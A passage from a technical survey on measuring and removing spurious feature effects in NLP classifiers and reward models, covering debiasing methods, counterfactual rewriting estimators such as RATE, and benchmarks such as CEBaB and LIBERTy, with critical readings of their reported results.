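Joshi and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice with a RoBERTa-large classifier trained on the MNLI inference data. RoBERTa-large predates today's prompted models. For an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, most of them labeled neutral, and for a necessary feature they used word overlap.

In one experiment, the researchers removed each feature from the classifier's internal representation using iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly finds a direction that reveals the feature and deletes that direction. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. After about 300 rounds, when word overlap was largely removed, accuracy dropped sharply on the high-overlap pairs that are not entailments. Removing negation did less damage at first, although its estimated PN is higher, but accuracy eventually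 fell suddenly for it too. A high PN therefore suggests that removing a feature may reduce accuracy, but it doesn't predict by how much.

A gentler approach is to balance the training data so that each label is equally common with and without the feature. Joshi and colleagues did this, then trained classifiers on examples either with or without the feature and tested them on the other group. A classifier trained on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it, and vice versa. One trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The high- and low-overlap pairs probably require different knowledge. For example, a model needs to know a synonym to see that "the whole week" entails "the entire week", and some geography to see that living in northern Canada entails living in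 a cold place.

Balancing also left word overlap as easy to detect inside the classifier as before, but made "!!" much harder to detect. Finding a feature in a model's representation is therefore weak evidence of bias, since a model must represent any feature it needs to do the task correctly.

Their results also make the low scores on HANS, the test set of misleading high-overlap pairs, harder to interpret. On pairs that are not entailments, RoBERTa-large got 56.2% right on HANS but 93.6% on high-overlap pairs from MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as sentences beginning with "Probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on overlap.

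### Informativeness and invariance

Balancing and removal correspond to two different definitions of a harmless feature. A feature is uninformative if each label is as likely in texts with the feature as in texts without it. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label, in which case a classifier should be invariant to it too. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to show that neither property implies the other.

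Suppose reviewers praise pizza 80% of the time and sushi 20% of the time. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, so the label is invariant to the food. But the food is informative, because a classifier given only the word "pizza" could predict "positive" and be right 80% of the time. That prediction would fail among reviewers who prefer sushi.

For the opposite case, suppose that the following four reviews are equally common:

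| Review | Label | Label after adding or removing the negation |
|---|---|---|
| The pizza is delicious | positive | negative |
| The pizza isn't disappointing | positive | negative |
| The pizza is disappointing | negative | positive |
| The pizza isn't delicious | negative | positive |

"Isn't" appears in half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, and so does "delicious", so neither word alone helps predict the label. Yet changing either word always reverses the label. A dataset can therefore be free of simple correlations between words and labels and still require the model to respond to both words.

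The table also shows a weakness in defining bias as a difference between two averages. Negation turns positive reviews into negative ones as often as the reverse, so its average effect on the label is zero. A classifier that ignored negation would also have an average effect of zero, so it would count as unbiased even though it got half the reviews wrong. Only the conditional effects, measured separately for positive and negative adjectives, show this error. Joshi and colleagues' measure has a related limitation: negation has a PS of 1 in this example, although the word alone does not predict the label.

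Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Eisenstein replied that almost any realistic dataset contains such correlations, and that the harmful ones are those where changing the feature would not change the label. Researchers can count correlations in the data, but they need to understand the task to tell which ones are harmful.

### Estimating a feature's effect on the label

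If a feature does affect the label, someone training a model to respond correctly needs to know by how much. Bansal and Sharma estimate this from labeled data. The direct estimator trains a model $g(W, Z)$ to predict the label from the feature $Z$ and the rest of the text $W$, switches the feature on and off in each text, and averages the difference in predictions. If the feature usually occurs in certain kinds of text, this estimate may include effects of the rest of the text.

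The propensity estimator adds a correction based on the errors of $g$:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(W_i, 1) - g(W_i, 0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_i \big(Y_i - g(W_i, Z_i)\big)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is $1/e(W_i)$ for a text with the feature and $-1/(1 - e(W_i))$ for a text without it, where the propensity $e(W_i)$ is the probability that a text like this one has the feature. Errors therefore get more weight on texts where the presence or absence of the feature is unlikely. If a text had a 1% chance of containing the feature and does contain it, its weight is 100, and a few such texts can dominate the estimate.

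The Riesz estimator uses the same formula but learns the weights directly instead of dividing by an estimated propensity. It relies on a theorem that guarantees a weight function $\alpha$ with the following property for any well-behaved function $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha(W,Z)\, h(W,Z)] = \mathbb{E}[h(W,1) - h(W,0)]$$

To learn $\alpha$, one would like to minimize the squared distance between a candidate $a$ and the true weights, which are unknown. Expanding the square leaves only one term that involves both, and the theorem replaces it with a difference that can be calculated from $a$ alone. The quantity to minimize is then:

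$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(W,Z)^2 - 2\big(a(W,1) - a(W,0)\big)\big]$$

To compare the estimators on data with a known effect, Bansal and Sharma put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of online comments and redrew the toxicity labels so that the word had an effect of a chosen size. The word matched a property of the comment in all but 1%, 5% or 10% of cases, and this percentage is the degree of overlap. The table gives the errors in percentage points for a true effect of 50 points.

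| Language model | Estimator | 1% overlap | 5% overlap | 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Direct | 20.4 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| BERT | Propensity | 47.3 | 31.4 | 13.2 |
| BERT | Riesz | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| DistilBERT | Direct | 17.0 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| DistilBERT | Propensity | 61.9 | 36.1 | 17.1 |
| DistilBERT | Riesz | 15.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The Riesz estimator is the most accurate here, though its error with DistilBERT at 1% overlap is still large. Its advantage shrinks for small effects. When the true effect was 10 points and the overlap was 5%, the direct estimate with BERT was off by 1.8 points, less than the Riesz estimate's error of 2.6.

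The smallest reported errors are probably too low. For a true effect of 30 points at 1% overlap, Bansal and Sharma report a mean absolute error of 0.62 for the Riesz estimator with BERT, with a standard error of 5.31 over three runs. Three absolute errors that average 0.62 cannot vary that much. The reported figures are more likely errors of the estimate averaged over runs, where overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a single run could be several points off.

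Even a perfect estimator would measure a feature's effect on the annotators' labels, which may be wrong. Bansal and Sharma estimated that, in the original comments, the word "gay" raises the probability of a "toxic" label by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13. They suggest that this reflects bias among the annotators, which a model trained to match these effects would also learn.

### Training a model to match the effect

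The methods that use such estimates retrain the model, so someone who can only write prompts cannot use them. The methods are still useful evidence on whether a feature's influence should be reduced to its estimated effect or to zero.

Bansal and Sharma's method, feature effect augmentation (FEAG), copies each training text with the feature switched and adjusts the labels of the copies. Suppose 60% of the comments without a word are harmless, and adding the word is estimated to raise the share of toxic comments by 30 percentage points. When FEAG adds the word, it relabels a random half of the harmless comments as toxic. Because the choice is random, the classifier learns the word's average effect but not the contexts in which the word matters. This may be adequate for a numeric rating, but it would not teach a classifier how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

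A 2023 test of the method used film reviews in which the rating agreed with the reviewer's verdict 90% of the time. Average group accuracy weights the four combinations of verdict and rating equally, including the two rare ones in which they conflict.

| Training of BERT | Overall accuracy | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| FEAG with the estimated effect | 89.4% | 63.4% |
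| FEAG with an effect of zero | 89.3% | 68.0% |
| Rating deleted from the text | 78.7% | 76.8% |

Setting the target effect of a rating to zero worked better than setting it to the estimated effect, and it did not lower overall accuracy, even though a rating is real evidence. One possible reason is that the classifier still learned to use the rating from the ordinary training examples, which count ten times as much as the copies. Deleting the rating lowered accuracy by ten points. For the word "kill" in online comments, the estimated effect was a better target than zero on both measures, but by less than a point.

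A wrong estimate can undo the benefit of debiasing. In the comments with an artificial word, the propensity estimate was off by 31 points, and a classifier trained on it got every comment right when the word agreed with the label and none right when it didn't. Training on the Riesz estimate hardly helped either, with 4% and 8% correct in the two groups where the word and label conflicted, compared with 4% and 2% after ordinary training.

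Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, propose a method called AutoACER that is meant to tolerate such errors. It adds a penalty to the training objective for each attribute, such as the race of a tweet's author:

$$\big(f(x) - f(x') - \hat{\tau}\big)^2$$

Here $x'$ is the text with the attribute changed and $\hat{\tau}$ is the attribute's estimated effect on the label. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear classifier, the estimates can be inaccurate as long as attributes with a real effect get sufficiently larger estimates than those without one. The proof uses a different penalty, which shrinks an attribute's weight more when its estimated effect is smaller.

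This condition fails in Kumar and colleagues' own experiments. In one synthetic dataset with a hidden confounder, a spurious attribute had a true effect of 0 and a causal attribute had a true effect of 0.29. When the spurious attribute was almost perfectly correlated with the confounder, the Riesz estimates were 0.70 for the spurious attribute and 0.29 for the causal one, reversing their ranking. AutoACER still produced a classifier that barely reacted to the spurious attribute. At one penalty strength, this held even when they deliberately set $\hat{\tau}$ to 1, a result they describe as a form of self-correction.

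The printed formula suggests a simpler explanation for the method's robustness to wrong estimates. Let $d$ be the amount by which the attribute raises the classifier's output. For a text with the attribute, the penalty is $(d - \hat{\tau})^2$. For a text without it, the order of subtraction is reversed, so the penalty is $(-d - \hat{\tau})^2$. If both kinds of text are equally common, the penalties sum to $2d^2 + 2\hat{\tau}^2$, which is smallest at $d = 0$ whatever the estimate. If the training code follows the formula literally, the method is robust because the estimates have little effect on training, and it would push legitimate effects towards zero as well.

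### Rewriting the data until the feature predicts nothing

A more recent method does without an estimated effect. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, rewrite the examples used to train a language model to follow instructions. Their aim is an information gain of zero, which means that knowing the bias feature $B$ does not reduce uncertainty about the answer $Y$. This holds exactly when $P(Y \mid B) = P(Y)$. They also want all answers to be equally common, so for every value $b$ of the feature and any two answers $y$ and $y'$, the numbers of examples should be approximately equal:

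$$N(y, b) \approx N(y', b)$$

They first train a model on the original data and use an automatic procedure to find the features it relies on. For each task, they select the most prominent feature, such as word overlap for inference and negation for sentiment. The model then rewrites as few examples as possible to balance the counts. For instance, changing "remembering" to "cannot forget" can add a negation to a positive review that praises a "refreshing visit" while keeping the review positive. Finally, they train the model again from its original state.

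Compared with ordinary training, training on the rewritten data raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.3% on HANS and from 71.2% to 75.2% on SNLI, which it had not seen in training. On MNLI, the source of the inference examples, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.8%. Gemma-2-9B, trained on the same data, improved from 65.5% to 67.0% on HANS. For sentiment, accuracy was already above 95% and barely changed, so the experiments provide little evidence about negation.

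Sun, Ding and colleagues classify "not" as a predictive feature with no causal relation to sentiment, whereas Joshi and colleagues consider it necessary. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because balancing makes "not" uninformative by itself but still allows it to change the label. A model trained on the rewritten data can still learn that "not" reverses the meaning of "delicious", but it can no longer learn to answer "negative" whenever it sees "not".

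The method does not estimate label effects, so it cannot be affected by errors in such estimates, but it needs correct labels. The checks that Sun, Ding and colleagues describe confirm that a rewritten text has the intended feature, but not that its original label is still correct. If a rewrite changes the meaning so that the label no longer fits, the model trains on a wrong answer.

Whether to use equal counts also depends on how the model will be used. If 80% of high-overlap pairs in real use are entailments, overlap helps classify pairs that are otherwise unclear, and a model trained on balanced data loses that evidence. That loss is worth accepting if the correlation may disappear or reverse in new data, or if using the feature would be unfair even when it predicts the answer. Neither reason justifies making a model insensitive to a word like "not", which affects meaning in the same way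 however often it occurs with each label.

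## Estimating the effect by rewriting the text

To measure a feature's effect on a prompted model, an experimenter needs two versions of each input but usually has only one. The experimenter can get the other by swapping a word, having a person or another language model edit the text, or searching for a similar existing text. All of these methods tend to introduce off-target changes, which alter something besides the feature. The crudest estimators don't account for these changes, while more refined ones are designed to limit them or cancel them out.

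### Swapping single words

Developers who want a language model to avoid toxic text often steer it with a toxicity classifier. If the classifier has learned that "gay" is common in abusive comments, the model may stop mentioning gay people at all. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, propose scoring each word by what happens when another word replaces it:

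$$\text{ATE}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{s \,:\, w \in s}\Big[f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{w'}\big[f(s')\big]\Big]$$

Here $f(s)$ is the probability of toxicity that the classifier assigns to sentence $s$, and $s'$ is the same sentence with $w'$ in place of $w$. RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in blanks, generates the replacements. Because the outer average covers only sentences that contain $w$, the word's score is an average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), despite its name. A sentence's score is the highest score among its words.

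Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that a spurious word can score at most 0.25. Their proof covers a simple classifier that rates each word by the share of toxic sentences among those that contain it, and gives each sentence the rating of its most toxic word. The proof assumes that the replacement is less toxic than the most toxic word in the rest of the sentence, and that every toxic sentence containing the spurious word also contains a word with a higher rating.

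Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) give the full argument in a preprint of the same title. Let $p$ be the share of toxic sentences among those with the word. In the toxic ones, another word determines the score, so replacing the spurious word changes nothing. In the others, replacing it can lower the score by at most $p$, the word's own score. The average effect is therefore limited to:

$$\text{ATE}(w) \le p \cdot 0 + (1 - p) \cdot p \le 0.25$$

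The bound does not apply to classifiers that combine words in other ways, such as logistic regression or a neural network. A score below 0.25 also doesn't show that a word is harmless, because an insult that people only use alongside worse insults satisfies both assumptions. Finally, 0.25 is far from zero, so if half the sentences with a harmless word were toxic, the word could raise the score of every innocent sentence by 50 percentage points without exceeding the bound.

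Madhavan and Wadhawan trained classifiers on comments from Yahoo! News and on tweets. The table gives each classifier's prediction for "gay" and the word's estimated effect.

| Classifier | Comments: prediction | Comments: effect | Tweets: prediction | Tweets: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.470 | 0.167 | 0.260 | 0.098 |
| Support vector machine | 0.371 | 0.154 | 0.265 | 0.033 |
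| Gradient boosting | 0.653 | 0.204 | 0.269 | 0.003 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.657 | 0.107 | 0.539 | 0.070 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 | 0.114 |

Madhavan and Wadhawan interpret a drop such as the one from 0.470 to 0.167 as a reduction in bias, but the effect would usually be smaller than the prediction even for an unbiased classifier, because the prediction is a level of toxicity and the effect is a difference between two levels. On the tweets, gradient boosting gives "African", "black", "female", "gay" and "Hispanic" exactly the same score, 0.269. This is presumably its output for any text without an informative word. If so, the drop from 0.269 to 0.003 mostly removes a baseline that has nothing to do with gay people.

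The tables also contain only words for groups of people, so they don't show whether a real insult would keep a high score, as it must for the method to be useful for detecting toxicity. A single swap can only measure the effect of a feature that consists of a word, while features such as length or tone require changes to the whole text.

### Altered representations and human edits

In 2021, language models could not yet reliably rewrite a text so that only one such feature changed. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) therefore altered the model's internal representation of the text. The method trains an extra copy of BERT to remove one concept from its representation, such as which politician an article is about, while retaining related concepts that might be confounders. The estimated effect is the difference between a classifier's predictions from the original and altered representations.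 This requires new training for every concept, so it does not suit a model that one can only prompt. The method also estimates only the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it, for example from praise to criticism.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) published *CEBaB*, a test set with counterfactual texts written by people. They began with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowd workers to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else alone. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The full set has 15,089 texts. For each text, five workers labeled every aspect and rated the review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

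With such pairs, one can estimate how the same kind of edit affects both the model's prediction and the correct answer. The table shows how many stars the rating rises when an aspect changes from negative to positive, first for human raters and then for a BERT classifier trained on the reviews.

| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
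| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and the aspects rank in the same order in both. But if bias is the effect on the model's prediction minus the effect on the correct label, BERT's response is too strong by 0.44 stars for service and 0.34 for ambiance. These differences are approximate because the two columns may not average over exactly the same pairs.

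Abraham and colleagues then tested whether existing explanation methods could predict the effects without seeing the human edits. As a baseline, they looked for another real review with the aspect ratings the edited text should have, and compared the model's outputs on the two reviews. CausaLM and most of the other methods did worse than this baseline, and only two of the six matched it on any of three error measures. The comparison was not entirely fair to CausaLM, which had no information about the direction of the change.

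### Model-written edits or similar real texts

Human edits are expensive, so Gat and colleagues compared two substitutes in 2023. In the first, ChatGPT rewrote each review to change one aspect and was told to keep the confounding aspects fixed. In the second, called matching, a program took real reviews that already had the desired value of that aspect and chose the one most similar to the original. Gat and colleagues also trained a model to judge similarity. The model should represent a review as closest to its own counterfactuals, then to real reviews that agree on the other aspects, and further from texts in which the wrong aspect has changed.

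They scored each method by comparing its estimated effects with the effects of the human edits. The error is the mean of three distances, which measure the overall discrepancy, the difference in direction and the difference in size. A perfect method would have an error of zero. The results below are averages over 24 changes and five sentiment models: three small trained classifiers and two prompted Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

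| Source of the second text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspect ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

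Rewriting was much more accurate than matching. Averaging over ten random reviews gave an error of 0.54, close to the 0.52 of the best single match. This suggests that much of the error in matching is noise from the many other ways two reviews differ. Averaging over more reviews reduces this noise but also brings in less similar texts. When Gat and colleagues used the specially trained model to explain DistilBERT's predictions, the error began to rise after about 20 matches, and with 100 it was as high as with one.

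The choice of pool matters even more. When the pool included the human edits, the specially trained model reached an error of 0.09, but anyone who has such edits doesn't need matching. Matching is useful in practice because it can be up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

A second test, on tweets about political topics, produced the same ranking. When the feature was the writer's apparent age, gender or job, ChatGPT's error was 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method and 0.66 for random matching. GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals for this test, so some of ChatGPT's advantage may come from the two related models editing in similar ways.

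Gat and colleagues also prove that estimates from approximate counterfactuals rank features in the correct order of importance. The proof relies on the model's expected output being the same for an approximate counterfactual as for a true one. A rewriter that tidies every text violates this condition, and averaging over more rewrites doesn't help because they are all tidied.

### Rewriting twice

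Reber and colleagues found this in GPT-4o, which corrected typos in nearly every text, whatever feature they had asked it to change. Their estimator, RATE, deals with the problem by rewriting each text twice. They developed it in 2025 for reward models, but it works for any model that turns a text into a number.

Let $R(x)$ be the reward for a text $x$, and let $\text{Re}(x, z)$ be the text after GPT-4o has rewritten it to set the feature to $z$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a text with the feature, the obvious estimate, $R(x) - R(\text{Re}(x, 0))$, compares a text that GPT-4o has not rewritten with one that it has. If the reward model gives lower rewards to texts with typos, the estimate includes the effect of correcting them.

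RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, which sets the feature back to its original value. Both texts have now passed through GPT-4o. For the $n_1$ texts with the feature and the $n_0$ texts without it, the estimators are:

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(x_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=0}\Big[R\big(\text{Re}(x_i,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

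$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}$$

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM gave the following scores to two of their examples, the first of which had typos in 30% of its words:

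| Opening of the original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of" (vowel) | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| "My girlfriend once brought around" (consonant) | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

GPT-4o changed the first opening to "Great to see some of" and then to "It was great to see some of". The typos disappeared in the first rewrite and stayed away in the second. From these two reviews alone, the estimates are:

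| Estimator | ATT | ATU | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | | | −2.4 |
| One rewrite | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Two rewrites | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The single-rewrite ATT is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, all of which is due to typos. With two rewrites, it is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole experiment, the estimates from original texts and from single rewrites moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words rose, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

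The second review shows that the method cancels off-target changes without undoing them. GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend" and then into "My ex-girlfriend". Because both rewrites mention an ex-girlfriend, the change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" does not affect the comparison between them.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the three estimators are correct on average under two assumptions. To state them, divide a text into the feature $Z$, the properties $W$ that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and the properties $\xi$ that it may change, such as typos. The first assumption is that the rewriter draws the new $\xi$ from the same distribution whether it adds the feature or removes it. The second is that the reward is a sum in which $\xi$ has its own separate term:

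$$R = g(Z, W) + h(\xi)$$

For a text that has the feature, let $\xi'$ be the changeable properties after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ those after the second. The expected difference between the two rewrites is:

$$\big(g(1,W) + \mathbb{E}[h(\xi'')]\big) - \big(g(0,W) + \mathbb{E}[h(\xi')]\big) = g(1,W) - g(0,W)$$

The two expectations cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, leaving only the feature's effect. Because the reward is additive, this effect is the same in the original text as in a tidied one. With only one rewrite, the expected difference would also contain $h(\xi) - \mathbb{E}[h(\xi')]$, the reward for the original's typos and formatting minus the average reward for those in a rewrite.

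By the same algebra, if tidying raises the reward, a single rewrite makes the ATT estimate too low and the ATU estimate too high. When half of the texts have the feature, these errors offset each other in the ATE, leaving a bias of half the difference in average $h$ between original texts with and without the feature. So if typos are equally common in both groups, a single rewrite gives the right ATE but the wrong ATT and ATU. The second rewrite therefore matters most for debiasing, which relies on the ATT.

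Both assumptions can fail. Lengthening an answer may add new facts, but shortening it cannot, so for length the off-target changes probably depend on the direction of the rewrite. Additivity fails if, for instance, a reward model scores helpful answers higher only when the spelling is good. RATE then measures the effect of helpfulness in well-spelled texts, which may differ from the effect in the originals.

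The first assumption also implies that the rewriter does all its tidying in the first pass. If each pass instead polished the text a little more and added 0.2 to the reward, the second rewrite would score 0.2 higher than the first from polish alone. The ATT would then be 0.2 too high and the ATU 0.2 too low. Reber and colleagues claim only that their theorem proves imperfect rewrites can give correct estimates in some circumstances.

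One can check for remaining errors by varying how strongly the feature correlates with another property in the test data. The feature's average effect should stay the same if it doesn't depend on that property. For this check, Reber and colleagues used about 9,000 film reviews, with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward model and length as the feature. They raised the share of long texts among the positive reviews from 50% to 100% and lowered it among the negative ones from 50% to zero. The estimate from original texts changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but became increasingly negative, and the RATE estimate remained stable.

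Another check tested a feature that should have a real effect, the helpfulness of an answer, with the answer's complexity as the correlated property. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, but RATE's were more stable.

### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. Estimates from original texts greatly exaggerated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artifact of such estimates. The company NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, including a bias towards length. RATE's estimates indicate that the new model reduced the length bias less than a simple comparison suggests, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

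They also print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Four of the answers are long and four are short. The originals score between 0.08 and 0.14, and averaging the differences gives these estimates of the effect of length:

| Estimator | ATT | ATU | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | | | 0.014 |
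| One rewrite | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much the second rewrite can matter. One short answer was a lower-case ramble about the history of shooter games. GPT-4o made it longer but also tidier, and its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain had not come from length.

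Part of the drop could also come from how much GPT-4o changes the length in each rewrite, since the prompt asks for a longer or shorter text without specifying a length. If GPT-4o lengthens a text a lot but shortens it only a little, the two rewrites will differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite did, and this alone would make the estimated effect smaller. Comparing the word counts of all three versions would show whether this happened.

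Some features make no sense for some texts. When Reber and colleagues asked for a change in the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until they told it not to. They recommend reading a sample of rewrites and revising the instruction before trusting any estimate. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them only about $60.

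### Texts from a known causal model

Outside artificial cases like the vowel test, nobody knows the true effect, so researchers cannot easily tell which estimator is closest to it. In 2026, Toker and colleagues addressed this with LIBERTy, a collection of texts from three artificial worlds whose causal structure they specified. A model has to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, which disease a patient has, or how good a job applicant is.

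Each world is a set of equations. In the nursing world, for example, this one determines the department:

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

$G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a number from 0 to 3 that encodes race, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The result, clipped to the range 0 to 3, encodes the department. GPT-4o receives all the values and writes an interview with the nurse. To vary the texts, Toker and colleagues also give it a template for the structure and a persona with a few facts about the person's life.

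A counterfactual keeps the same noise, persona and template, changes one feature, and recalculates everything that depends on it. For example, a male nurse with $R = 0$ and an illustrative noise value of 0.8 has a department value of 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric ward. If he were a woman, the value would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o then writes a new interview with both the gender and the department changed. It always chooses the most probable next token, so that chance does not add further differences.

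Annotators found 94.2% of the intended values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the job applications. They rated how plausible each counterfactual was as a version of the original, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5.

The difference between a model's outputs on such a pair is the reference effect. Toker and colleagues scored each method by how far its estimates were from this effect, using the same three measures as before, and by how often it correctly identified which of two changes has the larger effect on a given answer. The figures are averages over five models and three worlds, except for erasure, which they tried only on open models in the disease world.

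| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of each feature value | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted feature values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without extra training for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
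| Erasing the feature from the representation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This reverses Gat and colleagues' result on the restaurant reviews, where rewriting clearly beat matching. Here, rewriting does worse than every form of matching and gets the order right only about half the time. Toker and colleagues explain that both people and language models make a counterfactual by editing as little as possible, so rewriting does well when human edits are the standard. In LIBERTy, the standard is a set of equations that Gemini has no access to, while the texts used for matching come from the data-generating process those equations describe.

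Each test therefore favors the method that most resembles how its reference texts were made. A rewriter cannot know that a male psychiatric nurse would have worked in intensive care if he had been a woman, which matters when estimating the total effect of gender in a population with known statistics. For the direct effect, the record should stay fixed, so a careful edit is closer to the right comparison.

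LIBERTy's reference effects also include differences in wording. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so an answer can change in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the artificial world, so these differences are part of the effect by definition, although an auditor would call many of them off-target changes.

The size of the gap also depends on the model and the prompt. The best matching method uses a trained DeBERTa encoder, and its error is only 0.16 when the model being explained is also a trained DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, the error rises to 0.48, compared with 0.58 for rewriting. Toker and colleagues also tried several rewriting prompts on the job applications. They describe the prompt that held confounders fixed but let mediators change as the best, and used it throughout. According to their own figures, telling Gemini to hold every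 other feature fixed worked slightly better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57, but the difference is too small to change the ranking.

### Do proprietary models react less to demographic features?

The same pairs of texts show how much a feature changes each model's predictions, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in probability, averaged over the pairs. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa and Qwen on texts from the artificial worlds but only prompted Llama and GPT-4o.

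| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Hiring: race | Hiring: gender | Hiring: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 |
| True effect in the artificial world | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 |

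They conclude that proprietary models react much less to demographic features, probably because their developers trained them not to. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o, from 2024, is the only proprietary model in the experiment, and Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights anyone can download, reacts even less in four of the six columns. When race changes in the nursing interviews, GPT-4o reacts more strongly than any other model, well above the true effect.

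A simpler explanation for most of the table is that DeBERTa and Qwen learned the artificial equations from examples, while the prompted models had no chance to. This would also explain why GPT-4o reacts only about half as strongly as DeBERTa (0.215 against 0.415) when a patient's general weakness changes, even though no developer would train a model to ignore a symptom. To test whether safety training is responsible, one could compare the same model before and after that training. It would also help to subtract a paraphrase baseline, the change that a harmless rewording of similar size produces.

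## What an edit changes besides the feature

Replacing "man" with "woman" in a prompt changes a patient's gender, but the two words also differ in frequency and associations, and the model may react to those differences as well. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment because it combines the change of interest with other changes. This makes consistency, one of the three conditions that Feder and colleagues list for estimating effects, hard to meet with edited texts. Comparing texts that people wrote themselves avoids artificial edits, but makes the other two conditions, ignorability and overlap, hard to meet.

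### One feature, many wordings

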